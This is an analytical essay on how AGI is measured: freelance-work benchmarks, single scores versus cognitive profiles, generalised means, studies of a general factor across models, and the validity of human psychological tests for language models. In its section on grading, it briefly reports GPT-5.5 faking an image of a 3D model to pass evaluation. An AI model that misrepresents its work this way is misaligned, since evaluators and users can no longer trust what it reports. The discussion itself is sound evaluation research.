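The last result, about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, comes from the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rise from 2.5% took 13 months.

Better models account for only part of the increase. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the index's makers also improved the test conditions in 2026. They gave each system more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, not much less than the median price of human work.

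Grading may also become harder. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to decline as the systems' work became more complex. Automated grading is not yet a good alternative. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model of a bathroom. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice.

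### What a failed project reveals

A common objection to work tests is that they show whether a system failed but not why. In 2025 evaluators found that 45.6% of the AI systems' freelance projects were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% contained corrupted files, with some projects having several faults. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The system might have misread the brief, planned badly, lacked the right software or failed to check the result. Each cause would need a different remedy and would predict trouble in different jobs.

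Still, developers can sometimes correct a fault without knowing which mental ability is weak. GPT-5 lost many GDPval comparisons because of bad formatting, including black squares in more than half of its PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to check its documents by viewing them as images. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. This approach works well when the fault is visible in the product, but it is less helpful for predicting how the system will do in a job that nobody has tested.

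### The choice of jobs

The results also depend heavily on which jobs researchers choose. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared in the same month, but the best systems scored 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. A reader could conclude from GDPval that AI had nearly caught up with professionals, or from the Remote Labor Index that it could do almost none of their work.

Mazeika and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the kind of work. GDPval includes a lot of writing and administration, which models already did well, while the freelance projects include much more design, audio and video. The greater length of the freelance projects seems a less likely cause, because the Center for AI Safety found that systems did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The systems could finish some digital art or code in minutes but struggled to transcribe music, which a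 skilled person can do quickly.

Neither test covers "most economically valuable work". Both exclude physical labour and jobs that require dealing with other people, such as tutoring or managing a team. GDPval also gives the model all the information it needs at the start, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this context, the models did worse. Both tests also count a tie as a success, so a system could score 100% on each without outperforming anyone.

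Defenders of work tests can reply that every test is a sample, including a test of reasoning or memory, and that researchers can improve a sample of jobs. Official statistics show how many people do each job and what they earn, so researchers can check what a work test leaves out. No similar statistics exist for mental abilities. But some of the missing work is hard to test. To compare systems as teachers, for example, researchers would need to find many similar classes and follow the pupils for months.

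### Changing prices

Economic value is an unstable measure because it depends on prices, which AI can change. In the imaginary economy above, the office work was worth $3.2 million a year and the manual work $1.8 million. Suppose the AI system takes over the office work and competition cuts its price by 90%, to $320,000. If the amount of work stays the same, office work falls to about 15% of the total value. The system then no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work, even though its abilities haven't changed.

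The simplest solution is to use a fixed list of jobs and prices from a certain date, as statisticians do when they measure inflation. Mazeika and colleagues do this with autoflation, the percentage fall in the cost of completing all 240 projects when a client uses the cheapest acceptable option for each. Suppose three projects cost $200, $300 and $500 when people do them. An AI system completes the first for $20, fails the second and completes the third for $600. The client would use it only for the first, so the total falls from $1,000 to $820, and autoflation is 18%.

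Which system is better at economically valuable work can depend on whether one counts projects or dollars, even when each project has a fixed price. At launch, Grok 4 completed more of the freelance projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but the projects GPT-5 completed were worth more in total ($1,180 against $858).

A fixed list also becomes outdated as people move into new jobs. Electronic calculators replaced the people who once did calculations for a living, but could not do the jobs those people took next. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI is different because a system able to do all of today's remote work would probably have the general abilities to learn future remote work, provided that its developers had not trained it narrowly for the test. Chollet's concern applies here too, because the score alone does not show whether they trained it that way.

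### One person and a whole economy

The work-based and cognitive definitions also measure AI against different human standards. *A Definition of AGI* compares AI with one well-educated person, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues separate human-level from "economy-level" AI. No single person could outperform most lawyers, nurses and engineers at their own jobs, so a system could match a person in every mental ability and still fall far short of OpenAI's definition.

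DeepMind holds that tests of work and tests of cognitive faculties complement each other. This is sensible if a system's faculties help to explain why it succeeds or fails at work, which is an empirical question.

### Do cognitive scores predict performance at work?

To find out, researchers would need to test the same systems on both kinds of test under the same conditions. A simple correlation would not be enough. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so nearly any test score would appear to predict their work. With six models and ten faculties, researchers could also easily find a formula that fitted the results perfectly by chance.

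A better study would predict in advance which freelance projects a system will fail. Researchers could label each project with the faculties it seems to need, then compare those labels with the system's cognitive profile. A system with good perception but poor metacognition, for instance, should do worst on projects where mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. If the full profile predicted results on new projects better than the system's average score did, the separate faculty scores would be useful for judging what work a system can do. The evidence would be stronger still if improving one faculty led to gains mainly in the projects that depend on it.

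As zxsimon noted, very little research has tested such links for language models, but the two work benchmarks offer some clues. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failed projects to weaknesses of the kind the AGI Score measures. Systems often could not check their own work, especially in architecture and game development, where checking means looking at a 3D model or playing the game. They succeeded more often at projects that were mainly text or single images. However, the researchers drew these connections after seeing the failures and did not test them against measured cognitive scores.

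Two experiments with checking come closer to testing cause and effect. GPT-5 did better on GDPval when prompted to inspect its documents, and the Center for AI Safety reports that adding a critic improved the freelance work. Both results suggest that monitoring one's own work, which DeepMind lists under metacognition, improves the results. But the GDPval prompt also contained advice about formatting, and the critic was a separate agent. Neither experiment shows that a model with a higher metacognition score would do better work without such help.

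## Should the result be one score or a profile?

A cognitive profile is worth its extra complexity only if a single score would lose something important. Hendrycks and colleagues average their ten domains into one AGI Score. Burnell and colleagues keep their ten results separate and calculate no total. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes one score for each of its tests, such as ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and does not combine the scores.

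### The case for each

A single score can rank systems, show a trend and serve as a threshold, but a profile often can't do any of these. If one system is ahead in memory and another in planning, ranking them overall requires deciding how much each faculty matters. The research group Epoch AI publishes a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty using results from models tested on several benchmarks, so it can compare models released too far apart for any one test to suit both.

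A profile shows where a system is weak, which a developer needs to know to improve it and a customer needs to know before relying on it. It also lets readers decide how much weight to give each of the ten results, so a hospital and a game studio can reach different decisions from the same profile.

ARC Prize gives each test one score, so nobody has to decide how many points of memory are worth a point of reasoning. But it can do this only because each test has a narrow purpose, and readers still have to make sense of conflicting scores.

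In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten results along with the total, so they are closer to DeepMind on this question than their use of a headline number suggests. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, whereas in an average, strong results can make up for weak ones.

### How an average treats a zero

GPT-5's published results in the ten domains, as percentages of the points available in each, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which average 57%. The zero is for storing long-term memories. A system with perfect long-term storage but no mathematical ability would also average 57% if it otherwise matched GPT-5, though few people would use the two systems for the same things.

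Fares Fourati, a researcher at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, calls this property compensability: strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, published the same month as the AGI Score, he proposed replacing the average with a generalised mean. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Lowering the exponent p makes low scores count more. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = 0 it is defined separately as the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest score. For example, a system that scores 50 in two domains gets 50 at every value of p, while a system that scores 80 and 20 gets 50 at p = 1, 40 at p = 0 and 32 at p = −1.

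For GPT-5 at p = 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the ten scores, which gives 7.0, and squares that average to get 49%. At p = 0, the formula multiplies the scores, so GPT-5's single zero would make the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 gets 15% if that number is one-millionth of full marks but would get 39% if it were 1%, so the result at p = 0 depends mostly on an arbitrary choice.

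Fourati's final measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. He reports 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58% (Hendrycks and colleagues published 57% for GPT-5). The floor affects this measure less, since GPT-5 would still score about 22% without it.

The next table applies the formula to GPT-5's published scores and to two altered versions of them. One raises long-term storage from 0 to 30%, an improvement Fourati also considers. The other leaves the model as it is but merges storage and retrieval into one memory domain, as older versions of CHC theory do.

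| Exponent | Published scores | Storage raised to 30% | Storage and retrieval merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary average) | 57% | 60% | 61% |
| p = 0.5 | 49% | 57% | 57% |
| p = 0 | 15% (0% without the floor) | 54% | 54% |
| p = −1 | 0% | 49% | 46% |
| Average for p from −1 to 1 | 23% | 54% | 54% |

Fourati sees the large gain from a modest improvement in storage as a merit, because fixing a bottleneck should count for more than improving a strength. But merging two domains produces the same gain without any change in the model, while the ordinary average moves by only four points. A measure in which zeros lower the score so much is also very sensitive to how the list of abilities is divided.

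Fourati's measure also assumes that lacking one ability severely limits a system. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage would have an AGI Score of 90%, but only about 38% on Fourati's measure. The lower score would be fair if work were nearly impossible without lasting memory, but too harsh if good notes could replace that memory.

Fourati cites GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from about 10% to 18%, as outside support because they are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests do not share a scale. Commercial models have since passed 80% on ARC-AGI-2, but Fourati's measure could not give that score to any system that still scored zero for storage.

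His more useful warning, in the appendix, is that the ten domain scores are themselves averages. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning includes a zero for adapting to changed rules, and a weighted geometric mean of the same results is 19%. DeepMind's profile reports ten faculties separately, which prevents a strong faculty from masking a weak one, but it has the same problem within each faculty if the faculty's score is an average of its tasks. A system could be above the human median in executive functions overall and still be unable to switch between tasks.

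### Above the median in all ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues avoid a total score, but one of their statements treats the profile as if it had one. They say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may not match half of the people in all ten at once, because the people it beats at memory are not all the same people it beats at attention.

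A calculation that is not in DeepMind's paper shows how large the difference is. Suppose a system is exactly at the human median in each of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, each person would have a one-in-two chance of being no better than the system in a given faculty. The chance of being better in none of the ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

In people, however, such abilities are correlated. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the system equals or beats 1 person in 11 on all ten faculties. With that correlation, one factor accounts for 55% of the variation, which is typical of human tests.

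The figure of 1 in 11 comes from splitting each score into two equally variable parts, a general part shared by all of a person's faculties and a specific part for each faculty. A person is below the median in all ten faculties only if the general part, with its sign reversed, is larger than all ten specific parts. These eleven numbers are independent and come from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the reversed general part is the largest for 1 person in 11.

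By symmetry, another 1 in 11 people would beat the system in every faculty. The other 9 in 11 would be better at some things and worse at others. To match half the sample in all ten faculties, a system would need to be at about the 86th percentile in each. At the 99th percentile in each, it would match about 93% of people in everything, so DeepMind's statement that such a system can match almost anyone is much more accurate.

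DeepMind's statement about the median would be correct if it referred to total scores, because under the same assumptions half the sample would have a lower total than the system. But Burnell and colleagues chose not to calculate a single total score.

By this result, only about 1 person in 11 would reach the median in all ten faculties, which Kahn understood to be DeepMind's threshold for AGI. That threshold is above the level of a typical person, but it may still be reasonable for a system meant to do many different people's jobs.

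### When one number would be enough

A single score would lose little information if AI systems that were strong in one ability tended to be strong in the others. A system's total would then predict its ten separate results fairly well. This is why researchers look for a g factor in AI systems, like the one in people.

The usual method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If this sum captured all the variation, one number per model would be enough to reconstruct the whole table of scores.

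Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Developers had not run every model on every benchmark, so 58% of the possible scores were missing. His figure of 90% for one factor comes from the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks in his main analysis. Those benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

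Krakauer removed the effect of general progress by estimating how fast each benchmark's scores had risen and analysing how far each model was above or below that trend. The general factor's share fell to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks remained positively correlated. Progress over time therefore explains some, but not most, of the general factor.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer reports that one factor explained 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes this "fall" to specialisation, as developers stopped relying on the same approach of larger models and more data and began to build in reasoning, tools and programming skills. A still lower figure, 64%, comes from only four models on four benchmarks.

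The drop may be real, but the evidence is weak. Krakauer argues that progress over time can't explain the drop because each period is short. But the earlier period is thirteen months long and the later one six, so general progress had more time to raise the correlations in the earlier one. He also shuffled the scores 10,000 times to test whether a second factor was larger than chance would produce. It was not in any of the seven analyses with enough models for the test.

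Krakauer also reports trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. But the method almost guarantees an average near this value, whether or not any trade-off exists. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to a factor, as these did, the remainders of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. If those remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −1/4. The differences between pairs may be more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming, which hints at two groups of related skills.

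### Other studies of the general factor

Most larger studies also find a strong general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports another in scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weaker one in the data behind Epoch's index.

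| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |

The share is smaller in studies that used more benchmarks. The studies differ in other ways too, but a wider range of tests probably explains some of the pattern. Ilić and Gignac suspected that their own figure was too high because their benchmarks were so similar, so they declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence", which they would expect to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

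A small study by Haznitrama and colleagues supports this caution. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. Yet scores on Raven's pattern puzzles, shown as images, hardly correlated with that average (0.09). The Raven's correlation is based on ten models at most, so its true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. This is a reason to test more models on visual puzzles, but it doesn't prove that the puzzles measure a separate ability.

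Ryan Burnell, who later led DeepMind's paper, was the lead author of a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found a different number of factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the analysis found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Three correlated abilities are compatible with a general factor above them, as in CHC theory, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears.

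In the most detailed study, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared several possible structures. They used results from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks, including answers to individual questions as well as total scores. The structures included six unrelated abilities, one general ability, and a general ability combined with a specific one for each benchmark. They preferred the combination, which predicted answers they had held back better than a general ability alone did. The six unrelated abilities fitted the correlations worst.

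The scores for specific abilities reflect more than noise. In the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, larger models scored reliably higher on the general factor. Training models to follow instructions, by contrast, was associated with a large gain in the ability specific to an instruction-following benchmark and a loss in the ability specific to a benchmark of reasoning about stories. A single score would largely miss this trade-off. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. One number may therefore be good enough to tell strong models from weak ones but not to pick the best.

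Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for who had submitted each model, which only partly solves this problem. All six benchmarks are text-based, so the study can't show whether vision or hearing would follow the same general factor.

### Why abilities might rise together

Even a strong general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent", and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and anything that improves it improves performance everywhere. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

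Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent case in a second, much weaker component. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This matches Anthropic's focus on programming agents and suggests that effort spent on one ability does not automatically improve the rest. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence.

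The explanation affects how far anyone can trust a single score. If one ability underlies performance on all the tests, a high score on today's tests predicts a high score on a new kind of test. If developers have improved each ability separately, the score does little to predict any ability they have not worked on yet.

### Weaknesses that every system shares

A general factor would not justify a single score for every purpose, because these studies measure only differences between AI systems. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model scored zero, the results would not vary, and factor analysis would not reveal the shared weakness. One factor could then explain all the differences between models even if none of them could remember a conversation from the day before.

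So a strong g factor would support using one number to rank AI systems against each other, but not to say how close they are to people. That second use also requires AI systems to have roughly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people, and GPT-5, which scored 100% for mathematics and 0% for memory storage, does not. This is the best argument for DeepMind's profile, since DeepMind wants to compare AI with people. An index like Epoch AI's is used to compare models with one another, which is easier.

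### What would settle the matter

Testing many systems that different developers built at about the same time would give better evidence on the general factor, because general progress over the years would not inflate the correlations. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, but some of those benchmarks cover models from several years. The tests would also have to include abilities that studies have hardly tested so far, such as attention, social cognition and lasting memory.

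Researchers could use half of the tests to calculate both a single score and a profile for each system, then see which better predicts its results on the other half. Epoch AI similarly suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

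An experiment would provide stronger evidence than correlations. Developers could train each copy of a model on a different ability, such as planning or reading images, and measure how its other abilities change. Broad gains would point to one underlying ability, while gains only in the trained ability would point to many separate ones.

None of this would show how heavily to penalise a weakness, which is what Fourati's exponent, p, controls. To find out, researchers could compare systems with the same average score, some more uneven than others. If the more uneven systems did just as well at real work, the ordinary average would be adequate. If they did worse, researchers could look for the value of p that best predicted success, instead of averaging over a range that Fourati chose in advance. They might well find different values for different jobs, since an architect needs more spatial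 reasoning than a translator does. In that case no single formula would suit everyone, and users would need the separate scores.

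## Do human tests and human samples suit machines?

The separate scores in a profile are useful only if the tests have construct validity, meaning that they measure the abilities they are meant to measure. Some researchers doubt that tests designed for people measure the same things in a machine.

### The objection

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares using human tests on AI with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it was dead.

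They argue that a psychological test is calibrated for a particular population. Its designers try out questions on a sample of people, keep the questions whose answers vary together in the expected way, and check that the scores predict how similar people behave. The test can fail even for people outside that population. For example, the SAT, an American university entrance exam, is no use for assessing young children.

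A language model may reach its answers in a different way from people, so that its score on a human test doesn't reflect the intended ability. The ability may also not exist in the model as a separate thing, since categories such as CHC theory's come from differences between people.

Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models and help researchers improve them. They object to treating a high score as evidence of a human trait, because readers then expect the model to behave like a person with that score. A lawyer who has passed the bar exam rarely invents court cases, but a language model that passes it may. A US judge has already sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system generated. (Olawale Salaudeen, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* later that year.)

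### Digit span in a language model

Digit span is a standard test of short-term memory. An examiner presents a series of digits one at a time, and the person repeats them. The series gets longer until the person fails. The backward version, in which the person repeats the digits in reverse, demands more of working memory. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) notes that intelligence tests use the task widely. The AGI Score's Working Memory domain also includes recalling short series of digits.

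De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models on repeating lists of digits forward and backward. Adults average about seven digits forward and five backward. The models repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, and most could reverse 11 to 20.

On these results alone, the models would rank above almost everyone in a human sample. But a person hears each digit once and has to keep it in mind, while the model's digits stay in its context window, where it can refer to them as it answers. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such tests therefore examine the context window rather than working memory. If people could also see the list, most could copy out 50 digits, and the test would measure careful copying. De Langis and colleagues themselves call the comparison "inherently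 flawed" for memory.

To test working memory as psychologists define it, researchers would have to make the model hold something that is not in its context. They could ask it to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then ask whether the number is even, whether it is above 5, and so on. Contradictory answers would suggest that the model was not holding any number.

The same score can also imply different things about a person and a model. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with people on 13 psychological tasks adapted to text. On average, the models repeated 75% of nine-digit lists correctly, against 33% for people, but reversed only 61% of three-digit lists, against 96% for people. Someone who can repeat nine digits can almost certainly reverse three, so an examiner who knew only how well the models repeated lists would badly overestimate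 how well they reversed them.

### Do the tests keep their meaning?

Psychologists' formal requirement for comparing groups, called measurement invariance, is that test-takers with the same level of an ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a person and a model reason equally well, but the person has an 80% chance of solving a puzzle and the model only 40%, because the layout is harder for the model to process. The puzzle fails the requirement, and part of any gap in scores comes from the layout rather than from reasoning.

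Questionnaires have done badly on checks of this kind. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study in which Meyer and colleagues compared 56 language models with two human samples, of about 21,000 and 1,500 people, on 29 psychological instruments. Such questionnaires often include opposite statements about a trait, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". Correlations between the two kinds of item were negative in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positive in the models (+0.61 to +0.81), so a model that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with everything, explained 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers but only 9% to 16% in people's.

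*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in related practical tasks. According to Sühr and colleagues, the scores did not match the behaviour.

These results are weaker evidence about tests of memory or reasoning, because those tests have right answers and a model can't do well on them by agreeing with everything. Hou and colleagues provide more direct evidence on ability tests. They sorted their 13 tasks into five groups that psychologists use, such as working memory and metacognition. If working memory is a distinct ability in language models, a model's results on two working-memory tasks should help predict its result on a third, beyond what its overall performance predicts.

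Hou and colleagues made such predictions for families of models that they had left out of the analysis. Using the psychologists' groups reduced the error by 3%, with an uncertainty range from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. About 15% of all possible random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. The method could probably have detected groups as distinct as those in people. In 97 of 100 simulations with groups that distinct, no more than 5% of random groupings did as well as the true one.

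This is a reason for caution about any profile of separate faculties, but it isn't conclusive. On five tasks that the same people had taken, the groups looked more distinct in people than in models, but the difference was within the margin of error. Hou and colleagues also didn't test closed models, which include the most capable ones. They didn't give the text versions of the tasks to human participants either, so a gap between people and models might come from the rewording.

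Their Stroop results show how this could happen. The model has to report a written colour label, rather than name a word's ink colour, and ignore the word. When the two conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, and the models' fell from 93% to 56%. Because the model receives both the word and the colour as text, the larger drop could reflect confusion about which one to report rather than a severe failure to suppress a habit. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra interference was small and may have been zero.

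De Langis and colleagues had a similar problem with the flanker test. The models they tested were nearly perfect when all the letters in a row called for the same response, but only 40% to 60% correct when the middle letter called for a different one. People score about 93% to 96% on these harder rows. The other letters may have interfered with the models' responses, or the models may have had trouble finding the middle letter, which the easier rows don't require. Asking the models only to name the middle letter would help distinguish these explanations. Giving people the text versions would show how much of the gap comes from adapting the test to text.

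A model's metacognition score can depend on how researchers measure its confidence. Hou and colleagues asked models and people to answer questions and rate their confidence. People were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 71% of the time, compared with 57% for models and 50% by chance. The researchers then looked at the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers, which can't be measured in a person. These were higher for the right answer about 70% of the time. So the probabilities contained useful information about the models' accuracy that was missing from their stated confidence. The human test is still the better guide for a user who sees only the stated confidence.

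Bets are not always a better guide. In another task, 37 of the 54 models chose the same stake every time, including one that always bet low despite getting 87% of the answers right. When Hou and colleagues labelled the stakes A and B, then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models picked the same letter at least 90% of the time. Betting games such as zxsimon's need a similar check, or they may measure a preference for a label.

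### The replies

Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it achieves, not how it does so, so it doesn't matter to them whether a model holds digits in memory or reads them back from its context window. In a footnote, they say that mechanisms such as short-term and long-term memory are specific to people and may not be relevant to AI. They propose measuring only how well a system keeps track of information over time, and by that standard a span of 50 digits is a real achievement.

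They also call their list only a starting point and note that direct text input, which people lack, has its own weaknesses, such as trouble with spelling. A human reading test might miss these weaknesses.

This is a good reply if a score only describes how a system did on the tests, but it is less convincing when the score is used to explain or predict something else. Burnell and colleagues hope to use scores to identify particular weaknesses and help predict performance at work. Both uses assume that the test and the work depend on the same ability. The digit-span results show that this assumption can fail even between two versions of one test.

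Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only known example of general intelligence. This is a good reason to use the breadth of human ability as a standard, since a system that can't do what people can do is less general than they are, whatever the cause. It is a weaker reason to borrow the categories used to describe human abilities, because with only one example, nobody can tell which features general intelligence requires and which are peculiar to people.

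Measurement invariance may also be too strict a requirement. *GYROval* notes that one established index of human values fails it across countries, and that Welzel, who created the index, rejects strict versions of the requirement. DeepMind's tests could hardly meet it, since they are meant to include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that a poor statistical fit may come from an unsuitable method rather than a missing ability. A more practical standard is how well the scores predict results on new tasks.

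### Scales built from the demands of tasks

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from what a task requires instead of from how people differ. *Nature* published the study in 2026. Burnell and colleagues thank its corresponding author, José Hernández-Orallo, for feedback on their own paper.

The method, called ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the question is. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone secretly moved might rate 4 for social cognition and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average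 with the consensus of five people.

The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, calculated from questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Filling the test with copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to under 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. The ability also wouldn't depend on which other people or models took the test.

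Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands gives a prediction of whether the model will answer correctly. In an example from the paper, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

Zhou and colleagues tested a statistical version of this idea. They measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. The average was 84% for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for new tasks and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks (84%) but slightly worse on new ones (79%). (Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study, gives about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models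 such as GPT-4o. This seems to be the preprint's figure for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which measures ranking rather than accuracy. For new tasks, the preprint has 85%.)

Zhou and colleagues based their scales partly on human psychology, and their list shares attention, metacognition and social cognition with DeepMind's. However, they left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative about AI systems. The 18 scales predict results well but may not measure 18 separate abilities, since some rose and fell closely together and six predicted results almost as well as the full set. The questions were all text, and only about 300 were useful for measuring social cognition.

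To help settle which approach is better, researchers could test the same models with both DeepMind's faculty tests and ADeLe, then see which set of scores better predicts the models' results on new tasks chosen by a third group.

ADeLe's levels do not show how a model compares with people. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to add that comparison by estimating what share of the world's population could answer each question. ADeLe's designers had assumed that each extra level divides that share by 10. Romero and colleagues estimated that it divides the share by about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, but hardly changes it for comprehension. Level 4 therefore represents a much rarer human ability on some scales than on others.

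They had no test results from a sample of the whole world, so they asked language models to extrapolate from existing results. To check the method, they had the models estimate a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On a set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, while the subgroup's own results were off by about 7. On school tests from dozens of countries, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points and tracked the true results less closely than the subgroup's own results did. Testing people in countries that existing samples neglect would show whether the world estimates are any more accurate.

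### Which people to compare with

"Human level" also depends on which humans researchers choose, and DeepMind, the AGI Score and ARC Prize each use a different group. Burnell and colleagues do not say whether their sample should represent one country or the world. Only two to ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

Suppose an AI system answers 25 of 40 questions correctly on a reasoning test. The table compares this score with invented results for each group, assuming each group's scores follow a bell curve. University graduates stand in for the AGI Score's well-educated adult.

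| Reference group | Human results | The system's position |
|---|---|---|
| World population (Romero and colleagues) | Average 16, standard deviation 8 | 87th percentile |
| Adults with at least upper secondary education (DeepMind) | Average 22, standard deviation 6 | 69th percentile |
| University graduates (AGI Score) | Average 27, standard deviation 5 | 34th percentile |
| Untrained members of the public (ARC Prize) | At least two people solved each question | Fails 15 questions that people can solve |

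DeepMind would place this system above the human median. An examiner who required it to match the average graduate would give it no credit, and ARC Prize would report a large gap between AI and people.

The choice of human sample can even change which faculty looks weaker. Schooling probably affects attention less than it affects reasoning, so suppose the system's attention score is at the 60th percentile in DeepMind's sample and the 55th among graduates. Its reasoning score is at the 69th percentile in DeepMind's sample but the 34th among graduates. A developer might therefore work on attention after a comparison with DeepMind's sample, but on reasoning after a comparison with graduates.

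A system that had trained on similar puzzles would also have an unfair advantage over ARC Prize's beginners. The same could happen in DeepMind's tests, because even private questions may have a familiar format. Researchers could let some human participants practise first and report their results separately.

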